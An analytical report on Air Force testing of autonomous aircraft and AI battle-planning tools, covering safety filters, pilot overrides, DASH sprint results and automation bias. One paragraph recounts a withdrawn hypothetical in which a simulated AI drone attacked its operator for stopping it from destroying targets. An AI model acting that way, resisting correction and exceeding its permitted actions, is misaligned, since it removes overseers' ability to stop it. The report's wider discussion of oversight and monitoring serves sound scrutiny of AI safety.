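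A third weakness was the remote pilot's display. It showed whether the jet was in autonomy mode, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. Pilots should know when the agent is flying, since they may have to decide quickly whether to override it.

Bowers and Thomas judged the framework "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures that Bowers and Thomas called heavy-handed. This is a good reason to do the hazard analysis while engineers can still change the design. Their assessment is unusually frank for a military flight test, and much more informative than the announcement.

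Hamilton had attracted far more attention in May 2023, when he told a London conference that an AI drone in a simulated test had attacked its own operator for stopping it from destroying targets. He later withdrew the story, calling it a "thought experiment", according to TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, so it is not evidence of how any real system behaved.

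### AI-flown F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much testing it can do. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) program converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for AI. The modified jets began flying in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and an AI agent first controlled one in July, according to the Air Force Materiel Command release *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

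VENOM is mostly the work of organizations outside AFRL. DARPA and the Air Force started the program jointly (DARPA, 2026), and several contractors designed and installed the conversion kit under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. The Air Force's 53rd Wing and 96th Test Wing run it together, and pilots of the 40th Flight Test Squadron have done most of the early flying.

AFRL's clearest contribution is Terry Wilson, who managed AACO in 2023 and now directs AI development and transition at ACT3. He is deputy program manager of both VENOM and Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, the DARPA program that will use the jets next. In its announcement, DARPA didn't identify who trained the agent that flew in July, what maneuvers it performed, how many flights it made or how often the pilot took back control. The last figure would be especially helpful because it is the simplest measure of how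 much the agent still needs a human.

The next goal is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At longer distances, an agent depends on radar and data links to locate its opponent, so a simulator has to reproduce the errors of those systems as well as the physics of flight. The VENOM team has simulated combat at both distances since 2024, first one-on-one and then two-on-two, according to AFLCMC's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. James Valpiani, the DARPA program manager at the time of the July flights, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it.

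### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Although some questions remain unanswered, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program is already developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. TWZ reported in 2023 that the service was drawing directly on Skyborg's technology. As of the fall of 2026, the Air Force wanted 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026).

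The XQ-58A also stood in for these aircraft. In a training event that AFRL reported in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58As (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). The CCA program did something similar in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 drone from the cockpit (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

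Contractors' software now flies at least some of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). In November 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). AFRL helped show that such flights were possible, but its networks aren't necessarily in these aircraft, and its safety evidence doesn't necessarily apply to them, because a different network on a different jet needs its own tests.

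In December 2026, a YFQ-42 launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The launch tested whether the aircraft can release a weapon, not whether software can be trusted to help choose a target. The next round of the program could take up to six designs forward, and its concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

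### Whether testing has kept up

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems. They recommended giving a senior leader responsibility for the problem.

Flights since then have partly addressed this criticism by showing that the teams at Eglin and at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the X-62A flies, can safely test an untrusted agent in a jet. In February 2025, the Pentagon also published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. But a guidebook and a few skilled teams are not yet a standard process, and the weaknesses in the XQ-58A framework show why one would help. If every new program had been required to do a hazard analysis before finalizing its design, the XQ-58A test team would have had fewer gaps to cover.

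In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which independently oversees the services' testing of major weapons, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The order, which was not specific to AI, left fewer people outside the programs to question their results while the Air Force was preparing to buy autonomous aircraft in large numbers.

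### What outsiders can check

The CubeSat team published much better evidence of performance than AACO did. Readers can follow the satellite's pointing error over time, compare it with three kinds of ground test and see which faults the processor tests caught. For the XQ-58A, they have a flight time, a count of earlier flights and official statements that the mission succeeded.

Bowers and Thomas explained how the XQ-58A's safety mechanisms worked and where they fell short, but the results for the CubeSat's filter are still missing. The Air Force has good reasons to keep combat tactics secret, but it could probably publish how often the limiters clipped a command or the cutoff disabled an agent without revealing those tactics.

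Some test data from the X-62A is public. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter tested on the jet with the Test Pilot School in September 2024. The filter gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe backup turn as the jet nears a limit. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-load, altitude and position.

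Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but their published measurements show the g-load briefly exceeding its limits by a fraction of a g. They attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. Such a small error did no harm here, but engineers need to know about it when they decide how much margin to leave.

The pilot in those tests was human, though, and a network may strain a filter in ways that a person would not think of. The CubeSat results show a network in flight but not what its filter did. An airworthiness argument for a learned controller needs flight data on the network and filter together, including the moments when the filter overrode the network's commands.

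## AI-drafted battle plans and the human who decides

When software drafts a battle plan, an officer is usually the last safeguard. A program can check the plan's fuel and timing against written limits, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether a strike is worth the risk. The number of mistakes the software makes therefore matters, and so does how well people catch them.

Since April 2025 the Air Force has tested this arrangement in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and military coders write AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers use the tools in simulated combat. The Advanced Battle Management System team, which works to link the military's sensors, commanders and weapons, leads the series. AFRL takes part through its 711th Human Performance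 Wing.

The team's model of command and control divides the work into 52 decisions. The first three sprints each addressed one of these decisions: what could be done about something on the battlefield, which weapon to use, and how to build a full course of action, which is a plan that assigns forces, routes and timing.

### The first two sprints

In DASH 1, four company teams and one military team wrote tools that suggested actions, from attacking a target to resupplying a friendly unit. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold, the tools generated three times as many valid solutions, and machine errors were on par with human ones.

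The order of the runs favored the tools, because the battle managers had already practiced on a similar scenario before they used them. Starting half of the crews with the tools would have separated the effect of AI from that of practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could easily hide a small increase in errors.

DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Six company teams and a military team watched crews work without AI, then improved their tools over a series of 45-minute simulations. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people working with and without the tools, and the 711th collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

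Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that leads the sprints, said that people drafted three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI drafted ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that AI was 400 times faster per plan, taking 0.8 seconds compared with 320 for people.

Other participants gave different numbers. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the speed-up at 16-fold in a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. One battle manager remembered the unaided process taking about 10 minutes. Ohlund didn't explain his figure, but it may include the time people spent reading the recommendations, which would make it more useful than Claude's.

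The 400-fold figure measures only how fast a machine writes plans and leaves out the time an officer needs to choose one. An officer who spends two minutes checking each of ten plans needs 20 minutes, longer than people took to draft three plans themselves. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The tools ranked their suggestions so that nobody had to read them all, but this means the ranking largely determines which ones an officer sees.

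Claude also warned that not all the plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that uses a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An officer who knows the weapon could spot this, but a hurried one might miss it because the rest of the plan would look right.

Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks. Some errors seemed easy to fix. Ohlund said one change to a company's algorithm would have raised the share of viable and valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90.

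### The best machine against ordinary crews

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required full courses of action, which for a bomber attack might also include refueling, reconnaissance and a way to suppress air defenses. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund said that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

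The published speeds aren't quite consistent. Ohlund said AI was "up to 90% faster", which would cut 19 minutes to just under two, but he also said it produced plans in under one minute. The two statements may use different baselines. The machines were much faster either way, so the quality comparison deserves more scrutiny.

That comparison is between the best tool and people in general, and picking that tool after seeing the scores overstates how good it is. Suppose six tools are equally good, each producing a viable plan 80 percent of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The best of the six would score about 91 percent on average, by luck alone. With hundreds of plans per tool, luck would hardly matter.

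Henley doesn't give the number of plans, identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. Scores are also missing for the other tools, the best human crew and people working with AI. The last omission matters most, because the Air Force intends people to work with the tools.

Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the conditions were hard for the human planners. Most of the operators knew air operations but had to plan across several domains, using unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience in electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put everyone under time pressure.

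People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. People often forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. But the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to keep doing this as the data changed.

These conditions don't make the test unfair, because officers in a future war may well have to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, and a tool that helps them do so would be valuable. But 48 percent is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do familiar work.

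The 97 percent figure is also weak evidence about the kind of mistake Claude described, because the simulation didn't fully include weather. The people running the exercise announced effects such as closed airfields and delays themselves. A tool that ignored clouds when choosing a weapon might not have lost points for it. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, or false and irrelevant outputs, but a plan with no invented facts can still overlook a relevant one, such as cloud cover.

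Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Tools from different companies suggested actions, matched weapons to those actions and built the plans, while AFRL software called an orchestrator passed data between the tools. Space Force personnel worked alongside the Air Force crews for the first time.

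Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team had also gained a week's practice, so this comparison has the same weakness as DASH 1. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way, though early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

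Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody checks the intermediate results, the final plan is sound only about 73 percent of the time. The orchestrator makes it easier to replace a weak tool, but the Air Force must first identify it.

AFRL co-led the next sprint, in July 2026. A Space Force member led the crew, which did runs with and without the companies' tools while AFRL software assessed each run as it happened. Elizabeth Frost, who led AFRL's work on the sprint, said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in air and space operations.

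Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds, error rates or viability scores for the July event, which is disappointing because AFRL had built software to measure the runs. Ohlund said the experiments had begun to focus on game theory and would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real war, but they will make a score like "97 percent viable" harder to define.

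### What AFRL knows about trust

AFRL began studying trust in automation well before DASH. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the 711th, took part in a long-running study of F-16 pilots and Auto GCAS, the ground collision avoidance system. Ho, Lyons and colleagues reported the first year's results in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). The pilots interviewed generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but kept a healthy skepticism. The researchers also found that a display cue warning of an approaching pull-up might change how pilots fly.

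Interviews are a good way to learn why pilots trust a system, but they can't establish whether that trust matches its performance. The results are also hard to apply to battle planning, because Auto GCAS does only one job and other pilots hear about it when it saves a jet. A planning tool does many jobs, and an officer who rejects one of its plans may never learn whether the plan would have worked, which makes trust much harder to calibrate.

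DASH's evidence about trust is mostly anecdotal. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was skeptical at first but came to see some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her trust sounds fairly well calibrated. But the Air Force presented the operators' growing trust as a success in itself, when it is only a success if the tools are reliable enough to justify it.

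People can also trust AI too little. The War Zone described a DARPA test in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The STARS satellite program tried to earn operators' trust by giving them more control. In the prototype interface that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an operator enters a preference, such as saving time or fuel, and sees several predicted paths, each from a differently trained algorithm. The operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan, and can later override the network with scripted commands.

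The operator can also adjust the safety filter by dragging its constraints into a new order of priority, changing their values or switching them off. A timeline shows when and why the filter intervened. This could help the operator judge how much to trust the network, because one that needs constant correction is less reliable.

The team had hoped to let operators change the network's own priorities during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough. Most of the operator's control is therefore over the filter, which is awkward because the filter keeps the satellite safe. Operators sometimes need to relax a constraint. A satellite can't dock, for instance, while a rule forbids it to touch its target. But an operator could also switch off a constraint simply because it keeps interrupting the mission.

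As of January 2025, nobody had established whether the interface helps operators understand the satellite or trust it appropriately. Hobbs and colleagues left operator studies to future work.

### How much the human decides

The Air Force says it wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans and makes recommendations, not an AI commander that orders lethal force, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, said a human will always make the final decision. How much control that gives the human depends on what the software has already determined by then.

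In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said that a human in the loop helps create the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person makes "some final decisions". Ohlund's use of "on the loop" is unusual because the person still approves plans, though with much less say in what they contain.

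The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It also requires rigorous, realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

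The directive applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover software that only drafts plans for an officer. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, and would therefore probably apply if a tool chose targets and sent them straight to a weapon that attacked without further human involvement. In DASH, an officer still chooses and is bound by the law of war, but the directive's weapons review doesn't examine the software that influenced the choice. This gap is significant because one planning tool could influence attacks by many different weapons.

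### Whether officers would catch a bad plan

Critics doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard under time pressure. They worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions can't prevent it.

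The Army's Patriot air defense system is a common military example of automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the aircraft for missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) and argued that an organization's doctrine and training affect how far its operators defer to automation. So the Air Force can reduce or worsen the bias, even if training can't eliminate it.

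The danger remains even with a very good tool. If each plan has a 97 percent chance of being viable and errors are independent, a set of ten will contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time. An officer who has just approved 30 good plans in a row may not check the next one carefully.

The Air Force can fairly reply that people make mistakes without AI too. More than half of the options people produced in DASH 3 failed. Claude said that sitting at a battle manager's screen made him realize how much information battle managers handle. Col. Jonathan Zall of the Advanced Battle Management System team said AI would free people for decisions that "require moral judgement".

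This is a strong argument if officers get to spend the saved time on judgment. MASH gives some reason to doubt that they will. Sochia's team used the time to complete five or six taskings instead of one, which left about ten minutes for each.

*'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) cites experts who say the US military has to work out how to counter fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. That is a good reason to want sound plans quickly, but it doesn't make officers better at spotting flawed plans.

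Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in May 2026 not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). That advice is harder to follow when an officer has five taskings waiting. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is a risky goal if it leads officers to check the agents' work less.

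In future sprints, the organizers could put flawed plans among a tool's top suggestions, such as one that relies on an infrared sensor in heavy cloud, and count how often crews approve them. They could then repeat the test with more taskings and less time. The 711th already collects workload data, so it is well placed to find the point at which officers stop checking the tool's suggestions.
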